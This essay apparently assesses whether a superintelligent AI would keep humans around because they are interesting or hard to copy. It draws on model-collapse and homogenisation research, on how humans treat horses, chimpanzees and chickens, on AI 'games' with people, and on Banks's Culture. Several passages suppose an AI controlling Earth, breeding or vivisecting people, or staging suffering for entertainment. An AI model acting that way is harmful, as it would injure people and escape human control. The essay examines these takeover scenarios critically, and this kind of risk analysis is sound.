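The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy questions whether unpredictability is worth valuing. In the comments on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, she wrote that she decides what to do by working out which plan best serves her goals, which makes her largely predictable. If somebody's decisions depended instead on arbitrary quantum information left over from the early universe, she wouldn't regard them as a mind in any meaningful sense.

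Aaronson replied that people often have good reasons for each of several options. Someone may have equally good reasons to take a job in Lisbon and to stay at home. Either choice would be reasonable, but nobody could be sure in advance which she would make, and making it may change what she cares about. This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable choices must be senseless, but it doesn't explain why an AI should value her more than someone whose reasons pointed clearly to Lisbon.

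Kosoy then described an evil scientist who kidnaps a baby, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared himself, and returns her. The baby, Alice, grows up normally, becomes a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. The scientist has a record of the quantum state, so he could in principle copy it. Kosoy asked whether Bob should stop loving Alice if he finds out, and whether Alice would suddenly become conscious if an explosion destroyed the scientist's records.

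Aaronson asked her to extend the story by supposing that someone showed him a warehouse with a thousand identical copies of a person he loved, shot a few of them, and offered to print more. He thinks he would feel differently about the copies than he had about the person he believed was irreplaceable. He might cry if the last copy died, but he could come to accept the painless killing of some copies while others remained.

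Most people would probably feel some difference between losing a copy and losing the only one. The warehouse example shows that being replaceable might reduce how much others miss someone, but it doesn't show that a copy loses less by dying. Similarly, a second commenter argued about rewinding that hurting people isn't acceptable just because someone can erase their memory of it. Another reader noted that the copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences. After a few years, each would have memories and friends that no backup had.

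The warehouse also points to a danger in sparing people because they cannot be copied. If an AI could copy humans well enough, it would lose this reason not to kill them. The people it had studied most thoroughly might lose their protection first. Aaronson told Kosoy that he would change his view if the evidence went against it, and that this was a strength of the idea. That may be true of a theory of personal identity, but it is a serious weakness in a rule that protects billions of people.

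### An interest or a value?

In Aaronson's proposal, the AI would value humans as ends in themselves. It would protect them because they are intelligent and impossible to copy, not because it learned from them or enjoyed watching them, so they would be no less safe after it lost interest in everything they did. Like the AI that wanted titanium cubes, it would have no reason to give up this value.

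The exact form of the value matters, because an AI that wanted as many uncopyable minds as possible might get rid of humans to make room for smaller minds on analogue hardware. Aaronson's commandments avoid this by forbidding the AI to destroy any such mind, even if it could make two more in its place. This also rules out replacing a human with a better substitute.

But someone still has to put the value into the AI, and Aaronson suggests doing this with the same kinds of training that can teach an AI a stand-in for what its makers intended. If developers could instil his religion reliably, they could presumably instil concern for people directly, which wouldn't depend on unresolved questions about physics. Aaronson prefers a principle that doesn't favour humans just for being made of "meat", and an AI might find such a principle easier to accept on reflection. He isn't sure his idea would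 help with AI safety, and he says human specialness is no defence against an AI that doesn't care about it.

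## Language models that still draw on human variety

Developers of today's language models have a practical use for human variety, whether or not physics makes people impossible to copy. They train models on writing from the web, a growing share of which comes from earlier models. A model trained only on such output gradually loses variety, starting with whatever was rare. This is the clearest present-day case of AI systems doing measurably worse without human variety. It only partly supports the interest argument, because developers need human writing, and they already have a great deal of it stored.

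### Losing the rare things first

Suppose a simple model learns how often each metaphor occurs in a batch of 100, then produces a new batch of 100 at those rates. The next model learns only from the new batch. If one unusual metaphor makes up 1 per cent of the first batch, each metaphor in the new batch has a 99 per cent chance of being a different one, so the new batch lacks the unusual metaphor with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model learns a rate of zero for that metaphor, and it never returns.

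If the metaphor survives one batch, it can still disappear in the next. The chance that it has gone is about 53 per cent after two batches and more than 80 per cent after ten. It could become more common by chance instead, but eventually only one metaphor is left, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that it will be the unusual one.

Common metaphors disappear more slowly. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen items differ falls by 1 per cent of its current value with each batch, so about 37 per cent of the original variety is left after 100 batches and 5 per cent after 300. Larger batches only delay the loss. With a batch of a million, a metaphor with a 1 per cent share is very unlikely to disappear soon, but one with a share of one in a million has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in that batch.

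Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A model first loses rare cases, which is early collapse, and in late collapse its output has little in common with the original data and usually far less variety. Real models also make mistakes that the simple model doesn't, because they may be unable to represent the data exactly or may learn it badly. Later generations in the team's experiment therefore produced more of the most predictable text, but also some strange text that the first model would never have written.

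The team started with a small language model and trained it on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on unseen articles fell from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data each time, the models got only slightly worse.

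Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw their old data away. Their language models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but did as well or better when the output was added to everything collected so far. The simple model shows why. If the first batch contains the unusual metaphor and nobody deletes that batch, the metaphor can't vanish, and on average its share of the growing dataset stays the same.

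They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so a hundred generations add a hundred times as much as one. With accumulation, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on. The total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6).

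Even with accumulation, a model that generated pictures of faces still got worse, though much more slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses. The "real" data for the language experiments were children's stories that earlier AI models had written, so the fixed original collection that protected the language models from collapse didn't have to come from people.

### How much human data is enough?

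By 2026 few researchers disputed that a series of models collapses if each learns only from the previous model's output, or that enough real data prevents this. Researchers still disagreed about how much real data is enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. But *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that other experiments have found synthetic data harmless, or even helpful when developers used it carefully.

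Part of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if a model's error stops growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one that learned from the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at a high value has therefore collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

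More recent studies tend to find that models need more human data. In the image-model experiments in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), output stayed stable when 90 per cent of each round's data was real and new to the model. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a small fixed share of real data isn't enough, and the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that even accumulating data avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

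*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round of training to stay reliable in the long run. In this research, "fresh" usually means another sample from the same source, so the data doesn't have to come from living people. Old letters that no model has been trained on would do. But such records eventually run out, and they contain nothing about what people have done since they were written.

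### The artificial hivemind

Models may be less varied than people even before they learn from each other's output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. To score how similar two answers were, they used another program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

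For 79 per cent of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity to each other above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the team asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the sameness. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They found that even answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some sameness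 remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also point out that the original study included no human answers, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 requests in 13 languages to 23 models and compared the models' answers with ones volunteers had already written to the same requests.

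| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. There were only about three human answers per request. People also wrote much less than the models did, but the greater similarity among each model's own answers remained when the team cut every answer to 500 characters.

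Other kinds of writing show the same pattern. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found it in standard creativity tests, and *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found it in short stories. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), commands made up 47 per cent of human teachers' comments on essays and 73 per cent of the models'. Questions were uncommon in the teachers' comments and even rarer in the models'. Common features also crowd out rarer ones in model collapse, though here it took only a single generation.

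It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

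In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 25 text features separately, including wording, layout and how answers begin and end. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's own answers became more alike on most of the features that changed. However, different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 features where the difference between them changed significantly. Different models tend to say similar things in different words, and differences in wording matter less if the aim is to find new ideas.

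### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to make a model choose less likely words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which was meant to do this without producing nonsense, but 61 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because min-p's inventors never showed convincingly that it increases variety.

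They tried rewording the request instead. In one version, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to guess what most models would say and then do something else. Among answers with a clear main idea, these two versions cut the share using the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. By one standard measure, the number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The answers scored as much more varied on measures based on the kind of number lists Jiang and colleagues used, but that could reflect only a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences. The researchers didn't establish whether the answers were good.

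D K and Hatzel had less success with stories. Telling models what to avoid and making their word choices more random did little to make the plots more varied. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), however, one model with a special prompt and more random word choices used a more even range of words than people did in a word-association task, though people did better in the two sentence-completion tasks.

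Using several models adds more variety than asking one model again. Davey and colleagues found that switching models closes a little over half the gap between one model's answers and those of different people (0.107 of 0.200). Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that this also has limits, since the models they compared shared a narrow range of creative answers. Jiang and colleagues want developers to preserve variety during training, but they didn't test a way to do it.

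### Do people improve a team with an AI?

If models think alike, a person might help by noticing what they all miss. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will last. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points to chess, where a human and an AI together play better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. It adds that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI would by itself. It gives no figures for either claim, and because it says only "often", some doctors using AI may do better than the AI alone.

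A different view helps only if the team can tell when to trust it. Suppose an AI answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 70 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they disagree on 34 questions out of 100, with the AI right on 27 and the doctor on seven. A team that always knew whom to believe would score 97 per cent, but one that tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would score only 80. To beat the AI alone, the team has to settle more than 79 per cent of the disagreements correctly. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, the team has to settle almost 98 per cent of them correctly and can gain at most 0.7 percentage points.

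Chess and diagnosis usually have a best answer, so these examples are weaker evidence about work such as fiction. Patel and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received ideas from an AI and others worked alone. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative and better written, though the stories were more alike. The experiment didn't show that people improved on what the AI would have written, because it compared assisted writers only with unassisted ones. But it suggests that people who work with the same AI may lose some of the variety they were supposed to bring to the team.

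### Would the need last?

For now, developers have good reason to want human writing, both new and old. That could change if they find better ways to filter synthetic data or to train models that differ from each other. An AI might also get new information from instruments and experiments, or variety from artificial minds designed to provide it. Developers' need for data is also only a reason to keep people writing, and people could write without living well or choosing their subjects.

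There are some signs that the need for human variety won't fade as models improve. Davey and colleagues found that the gap in variety between models and people was larger in languages the models handled better. Patel and colleagues found that newer models gave more similar answers, even when asked to be original. But both studies tested models that developers had trained mainly to be useful, so neither shows what developers could achieve if variety were the main goal.

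A better test would train two series of models over several generations. The first would get a fixed archive of human writing and the best available synthetic data, including the output of AIs designed to be different. The second would get the same archive but, in place of the synthetic data, an equal amount of new human writing. If the second series kept producing more useful new ideas than the first, and its lead didn't shrink, that would suggest a lasting need for living writers. The comparison would have to exclude ideas about people or recent events, since new writing obviously helps a model keep up with the news.

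Such a test would need text that people wrote themselves, which is getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set of human answers to compare with the models' answers, but they suspected that an AI had written most of the set.

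## Horses, chimpanzees and hens

Developers find human writing useful today, but that is weak evidence about what they, or an AI, would do if it stopped being useful. Humans have already been in the stronger position in their dealings with other animals. Horses lost most of their work within a human lifetime. People find chimpanzees fascinating but have little practical use for them. Chickens are so useful that people keep more than 20 billion of them at any one time.

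### Horses after the tractor

The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at 26.5 million in 1915, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). Cars and tractors then took over most of their work, and by 1960 only 3.1 million were left.

| Year | Horses (millions) | Share of the 1915 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | 81% |
| 1915 | 26.5 | 100% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 71% |
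| 1945 | 11.6 | 44% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 1986 | 5.3 | 20% |
| 2003 | 9.2 | 35% |
| 2017 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 2023 | 6.65 | 25% |

The figures up to 1960 include mules. The later ones come from the American Horse Council, a lobbying organisation with different methods. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Oklahoma Horse Industry Trends* gives the 1986 estimate. American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* gives the estimate for 2017, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* gives the latest. Other counts are much lower. The Department of Agriculture found only 3.75 million in 2002, but Kilby explains that it surveyed farms and missed many people who keep a few horses at home.

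In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the horse population fell by "upwards of 80 percent" from a peak around 1910, and that the same fate would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Their figure is right for the low point, when the population was 88 per cent below the peak. They don't mention that it then roughly tripled by 2003. It has since shrunk and is now 75 per cent below the peak.

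They also describe a "massive upsurge in death", which population counts can't confirm. A horse can live for 25 years or more, and this decline took 45, so owners could have caused much of it by not breeding replacements. An AI could likewise limit human births, shrinking humanity to a tenth of its size over a century without killing anyone. That would be far better than a massacre but would still leave far fewer people.

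People now keep horses mostly for pleasure and sport. Of the 9.2 million horses in the United States in 2003, owners used 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, according to the American Horse Council's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever* (2005). The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) found that only about 3 per cent of household-owned horses in the state did traditional work such as farming and ranching.

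Recreational horses support the interest argument, because people keep millions of these large animals without needing them and pay a lot to do it. Maryland owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $10,000 a year on the upkeep of each recreational horse. Only 1.23 per cent of the state's households owned one, so a species can survive because a small minority of people like it. If there were many AIs, a few that liked humans might be enough to keep humans around, provided those few had their own resources and the others left them alone.

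But the people who kept horses for pleasure kept different kinds from those used for work. According to the American Horse Council Foundation, breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while mules and donkeys declined. Affection hasn't kept the numbers steady either, as people who love horses may still decide they can't afford another. Registrations across eleven breeds were 55 per cent lower in 2022 than in 2001, and the foundation attributes part of the fall to the recession that began in 2007.

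Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decline would have been even worse if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride. Nobody has built such a horse, but ranches offer a partial test. *Pasture Prime*, an analysis by the American agricultural lender Farmer Mac, reports that many ranchers have replaced horses with off-road vehicles as the vehicles have got better at crossing rough ground. Others keep horses because vehicles still can't cross some terrain, or because they prefer the way cattle respond to a horse. Demand for horses for leisure and sport has held up better, perhaps because a vehicle is a poor substitute for a horse's companionship.

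Some American horses also live free. Until the 1960s, people could round up wild horses to tame them or sell them for pet food. A 1971 law protected the herds on federal land in the West, and Kilby describes how the government has tried to limit their numbers since. It decided that the land had room for 28,000 horses and burros alongside other uses such as grazing, logging and mining. In March 2006 there were about 32,000 on the range and another 26,000 in holding facilities and pastures. Officials remove the surplus animals, offer them for adoption and use birth control to slow the herds' growth.

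### The chimpanzees that nobody decided to kill

In his interview with Patel, Musk pointed out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees and have chosen not to. *Pan troglodytes, Chimpanzee* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016) reports that killing or capturing chimpanzees is illegal in every country where they live wild. The assessment is part of the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's record of how close species are to extinction.

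The same assessment lists chimpanzees as Endangered, with a falling population. The assessors suspect that the population will shrink by more than half between 1975 and 2050, about three chimpanzee generations. Chimpanzees have almost certainly disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso and Togo.

The assessment's estimates for the four subspecies add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 wild chimpanzees. The rise from the 2003 estimate of 173,000 to 300,000 doesn't mean that there are more chimpanzees, because the newer total includes a large population in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in an area that researchers had thought was outside the species' range. Researchers also raised their estimate for the western subspecies because they had better data, according to Mongabay's *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53,000, but development threats loom* (2019). At the sites with repeated surveys, western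 chimpanzees declined by about 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014. More recently, *Ape Population Abundance Estimates*, a site-by-site list of surveys, concluded that most ape populations were declining or had an unknown trend.

Very few of the people responsible for these losses want chimpanzees to die out. Humle and colleagues say poaching is the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, but hunters usually shoot them after coming across them by chance, and wire snares set for other animals also catch them. Farmers clear the forest for crops, and logging companies build roads that let hunters in. Oil palms would grow well on 42 per cent of the land where African apes live. Enforcement of the laws is generally weak, and most chimpanzees live outside protected areas. This is much closer to the indifference that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy than to a decision to exterminate a species.

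Musk's comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that a powerful species may choose not to wipe out a weaker one. The weaker species may still decline because the stronger one wants its land for something else.

### Interest or concern?

Chimpanzees are a useful test of whether human interest protects a species, because few wild animals have attracted more of it. The most famous live in Gombe National Park in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began her research in 1960 and discovered that they make tools. The park had roughly 150 chimpanzees then and about 77 in 2024, according to eTurboNews' *Tanzania's Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall's Era*.

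Disease has caused more than half of the recorded deaths at Gombe. Farms and settlements have also cut off the park, which covers less than 34 square kilometres, from other chimpanzee habitat. None of this proves that research harmed the chimpanzees. Without people's interest in them, there might be no park, and farmers might have cleared the forest long ago. But the population still fell despite 60 years of that interest.

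Attracting interest can also be dangerous in itself. Chimpanzees catch many human diseases, and Humle and colleagues report that infections are the main cause of death in several populations that have become used to people. They warn that researchers and tourists can pass on diseases unless somebody manages the risk. An AI wouldn't pass on influenza, but the way it observed people could still affect them.

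It is hard to say how much of the protection chimpanzees have comes from people's interest in them and how much from concern for them, but trade gives some indication. CITES, the convention that regulates international trade in endangered species, lists all the great apes in its strictest category, according to the CITES report *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2025). Mongabay's *Chimpanzees and gorillas among most traded African primates, report finds* (2026) reports that the remaining legal cross-border trade in chimpanzees and gorillas is mainly for scientific research and transfers between zoos. So people's interest in apes is a reason for some of the exceptions. Concern better explains the sanctuaries in Africa, which house close to a thousand chimpanzees confiscated from traffickers and owners. Most of these animals have little to offer science, and looking after them costs money for decades.

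The mountain gorilla is a more encouraging case. Its numbers fell below 620 in the 1980s but have since recovered through intensive conservation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026). Tourists pay to see these gorillas, so people's interest in them has probably helped to fund their protection. Over the past 20 years, however, poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict have reduced the closely related eastern lowland gorilla by about 60 per cent, to fewer than 7,000. It is hard to argue that one is much less interesting than the other, so the different outcomes seem to depend on how well people have been able to protect them.

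### Bred for one thing

Chickens are numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farmers have bred some to lay more eggs and others to grow more meat.

In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a comparison of a commercial meat chicken from 2005 with a strain that nobody had selected for growth since 1957. At eight weeks, the older type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. Both had eaten the same modern feed, so the difference was almost entirely due to breeding.

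Many meat chickens grow too fast for their legs. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues reported on 51,000 meat chickens in British flocks, at an average age of 40 days. Of these, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk at all, even though farms were already culling the worst cases. The risk was highest where birds grew fastest. A commercial egg-laying hen lays around 300 eggs a year, while the wild junglefowl she descends from lays perhaps a dozen. Each shell takes calcium, some of it from her bones, which then break more easily.

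Breeders wanted more meat from chickens and made them lame as a side effect. Sound legs mattered to the breeders only as far as lameness reduced the amount of meat they could sell. If an AI bred people for unpredictability, their health or happiness would likewise matter only if it made them more unpredictable. Affection for an animal doesn't always prevent such harm. People who adore pugs have bred them with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

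Farmed cattle lose freedom. Even farmers who know their animals well don't let them choose their mates, because breeding matters too much to the farm's income. Yudkowsky and Soares expect cows to become much rarer if companies learn to make beef without them. They also say that some people press farms to treat chickens better because they care about chickens, and that a desire for cheap eggs would never lead to that pressure. That seems generally right, although a farmer who only wants eggs still has a reason to prevent suffering that stops hens from laying.

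### Animals kept to be looked at

Zoos are the closest real example of the interest argument, since they keep many animals because visitors like to watch them. A good zoo gives its animals food, medical care and safety from predators. But many of these animals still develop repetitive or abnormal habits that are rare in the wild, such as pacing the same route for hours.

In a 2011 study, Lucy Birkett and Nicholas Newton-Fisher watched 40 chimpanzees living in social groups in six accredited zoos. All 40 showed some abnormal behaviour, such as rocking or eating faeces. Some behaved this way far more than others, but the researchers couldn't explain the variation by age, sex or upbringing.

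Zoos try to reduce such behaviour through enrichment, such as puzzle feeders, new objects and more complicated enclosures. Ronald Swaisgood and David Shepherdson reviewed the results in 2005 and found that enrichment significantly reduced repetitive behaviour in a little over half of cases. Some animals may keep a habit they formed in a worse place, so the behaviour doesn't always mean they are suffering now.

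Visitors' interest may do zoo animals some good. Most people would rather see a bear forage than pace, which gives the zoo a reason to improve the enclosure. An AI that wanted to see people behaving naturally might have a similar reason to give them varied and comfortable surroundings, but it would have less reason to care about misery that didn't show in their behavior.

### How far the comparison goes

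Humans are fond of animals in a way that an AI might not be. We evolved to look after helpless infants and live in groups, and much of our affection for horses and young chimpanzees probably comes from those instincts. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI built in a hurry is unlikely to care about us even slightly. But developers can at least try to make an AI care about humans, whereas nobody designed humans to care about chimpanzees. If the developers succeeded, people might do much better than any of the animals in these cases.

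Humans are also poor at making substitutes. We can breed a faster horse over many generations, but we can't design a new animal that is better company. Horses recovered when machines had replaced only their work. A superintelligence probably could design better company, which makes the horses' recovery less reassuring.

However, humanity might be less of a burden to an AI than horses and chimpanzees are to people. Looking after a horse takes a noticeable part of a family's income, and a protected forest is land that poor farmers could use. An AI with most of the solar system's energy might need a much smaller share of its resources to keep humanity than Americans spend on their horses. It might also be better at protecting what it wanted to protect. Chimpanzees are declining partly because governments that have banned killing them can't enforce the ban in remote forests. A single AI in control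 of Earth could enforce its own rules, but that control would also leave people nowhere to go if they disliked how it treated them.

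## Humans as entertainment, and the problem of manufactured drama

An AI that enjoyed human company might treat people much better than farmers treat hens. It could invent games for them, play at their level and look after them between games. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (2016), Isaksen, Togelius and two other games researchers from New York University explored this possibility by analogy with the games that adults play with children, experts with novices and people with animals.

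### Four kinds of game

The researchers sorted these games by what happens between the players.

| Type of game | What defines it | How people play it | What a superintelligence might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Everyone enjoys it, and players usually join by choice | Hide-and-seek, golf with a handicap, fetch | Stage car chases in which nobody can get hurt |
| Learning | The stronger player teaches the weaker one | Coaching, dog tricks | Teach quantum mechanics through a perfectly paced game |
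| Observation | One side watches and takes no active part | Birdwatching, fish tanks, watching professional sport | Set up fictional or historical worlds and watch people explore them |
| Domination | The weaker player doesn't enjoy it and may have no choice | Bullfighting, attacking beginners in online games | Force people to play, or breed them for contests |

The friendly games sound like fun. A superintelligence might organise a worldwide treasure hunt, or send a giant monster to devour cities until people worked together to defeat it. It would hold back, as a parent does at noughts and crosses, because it would want to entertain people and wouldn't mind losing.

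Isaksen and colleagues give several reasons why an AI might play. Its makers might build in a desire for games, or it might have started as a copy of a human brain and kept the human taste for them. Play is also a safe way to learn, which the researchers connect with Schmidhuber's theory. They suggest that an AI might play with humans because we would be the most capable minds on the planet apart from the superintelligences, and different enough from them to be worth exploring. They also think a superintelligence might fail to predict people in detail, just as people often fail to predict much simpler organisms.

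They even find a role for humans in contests between AIs. They imagine a hundred people making alliances and betraying each other, each privately advised by an AI. The AIs could play better alone, but the people would add "drama and uncertainty". However, dice also add uncertainty, and a hundred weaker AIs with odd personalities might supply the drama.

Some scenarios that are bad for humans involve no cruelty. An AI trained to win as many games as possible might force everyone alive to play against it constantly. Another might make people play a game for their own good, like a parent determined to raise a tennis champion. AIs might breed and train humans for competitions, as people do with show dogs. Or they might use people as playing pieces, as researchers have already done with live bacteria. One defence of the bacteria games is that bacteria aren't self-aware, exist in limitless numbers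 and are killed by humans all the time anyway, and a superintelligence might think much the same about us.

Friendly games can also turn bad. Tickling starts as fun and sometimes ends with a child crying for it to stop, and according to the paper, it can be hard to judge when play has gone too far. A superintelligence that played practical jokes by meddling in people's social lives would face the same difficulty, and its victims might be unable to stop it.

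Dogs feature in all four types of game. People throw balls for them, teach them tricks, watch them play in parks and, illegally in most countries, make them fight. All of these people find dogs entertaining, but whether the dog has a good time depends on whether its owner cares about that. A fighting dog would gain nothing by being more exciting to watch. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that AI systems will someday need ethical limits on play. They don't think copying existing human ethics would be enough, because people already play domination games.

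### The Culture

Musk told Patel that a good future would probably look most like the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The Culture is a fictional civilisation of about thirty trillion people, where nobody goes hungry or has to work. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes how artificial intelligences called Minds govern the worlds where the Culture's citizens live. The Minds are vastly more capable than humans, yet seem happy to have them around.

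In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) wrote that earlier AIs designed these machines to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to find their own thoughts rewarding. He wrote that interest "comes from the unknown", and that a perfectly understood universe without diversity would be "anathema to any self-respecting AI". An AI would therefore think it mad and, worse, boring to fill the galaxy with copies of one machine.

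This is very close to Musk's remark about identical robots. But Banks describes the galaxy, rather than humans, as inexhaustibly interesting, and the Minds could explore it without any humans aboard. He accepts that real AIs might refuse to deal with the species that made them. He also thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help, and notes that programmers might be able to design them with this in mind. So even in his account, an AI's willingness to keep human company may depend on its design.

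Affection could also explain why the Minds treat people so well. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) finds that the humans and AIs in three of the novels have much in common, including highly developed emotions. Minds with such emotions could remain fond of people long after people stopped surprising them.

A common objection to the Culture is that its humans hardly matter. According to Wikipedia's article *The Culture*, the novels mention a vote about one war and a tiny number of people with exceptional powers of reasoning, but few other biological characters take part in high-level decisions. Some characters wonder whether the Culture's democracy is partly a sham. Banks wrote that its citizens would find life slightly empty if they only enjoyed themselves, and that they need the good works of Contact, the organisation that deals with other societies,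 to feel "vicariously useful".

This objection seems a little unfair as a complaint about the citizens' lives, since few people today take part in high-level decisions either, and Culture citizens have no hereditary diseases and can switch off pain. It is a stronger objection to the idea that the Minds keep humans because they find them interesting. If humans change almost nothing, the Minds can't be keeping them for their effect on events, and a Mind that had watched billions of comfortable lives would probably learn very little from one more.

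Banks had to interest human readers, so most of his Culture novels are about wars, secret missions or crueller societies outside the Culture rather than comfortable lives within it. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine blackmails a champion player, who is bored with his easy life, into travelling to a brutal empire where a game decides who rules. The Culture's AIs do this to bring down the empire, not to amuse themselves, but the result is much more exciting than his life at home. An AI with a reader's tastes might want to arrange something similar.

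### When suffering is interesting

In his Astral Codex Ten post on Musk's plan, Scott Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. Even if it started by helping humans flourish, it could make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or lose interest as scientists did with their happy rats.

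Alexander doubts that an AI would leave human society intact for the sake of research, since it might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations. He also imagines an AI that finds fingerprint growth endlessly complex and human cooking dull, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and feeds the remaining people sludge. The example is partly a joke, but he is right to warn that an AI could find humans interesting without caring about anything people value in themselves.

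He also argues that if Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could tell it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people. An AI built from the start to be maximally curious would have no reason to obey him.

A participant in the discussion of *Curiosity as a Solution to AGI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, objected that a curious AI might not realise people were interesting until it had already destroyed them. Another suggestion in the discussion was to prevent such an AI from ever using more than 1 per cent of its resources on one project. That would limit the resources an experiment used, but it would do little to limit the harm. Earth receives such a tiny share of the Sun's energy that an AI with the Sun's whole output could starve everyone on Earth as an experiment and stay far below its limit.

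Human taste in stories is not reassuring, because most popular stories are about people in trouble, and audiences get bored when nothing goes wrong. An AI that learned from our stories what counts as interesting could easily learn the same preference. It might leave some people in poverty to see what they did in desperation, or give a small elite a cure for ageing and watch how everyone else reacted.

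Manufactured drama is conflict, danger or hardship that a powerful party arranges because it finds the result interesting to watch. Roman gladiator fights are an example. Owners spent heavily on feeding and training their gladiators, and the famous doctor Galen treated gladiators in Pergamon early in his career. Because a gladiator was worth more in good condition, he could have better food and medical care than many free people, but he could still die in front of a crowd for its entertainment.

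Most people who enjoy war films have no wish to start a war. One reason is that they care about the people who would get hurt. An AI that cared in the same way would have a reason to protect people whether or not they were entertaining. Another reason is that fiction is good enough and takes far fewer resources. But an AI that was satisfied with fiction wouldn't need real people. So an AI that cared only about drama would either put people through real drama or have no use for them.

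### Calm, freedom or conflict

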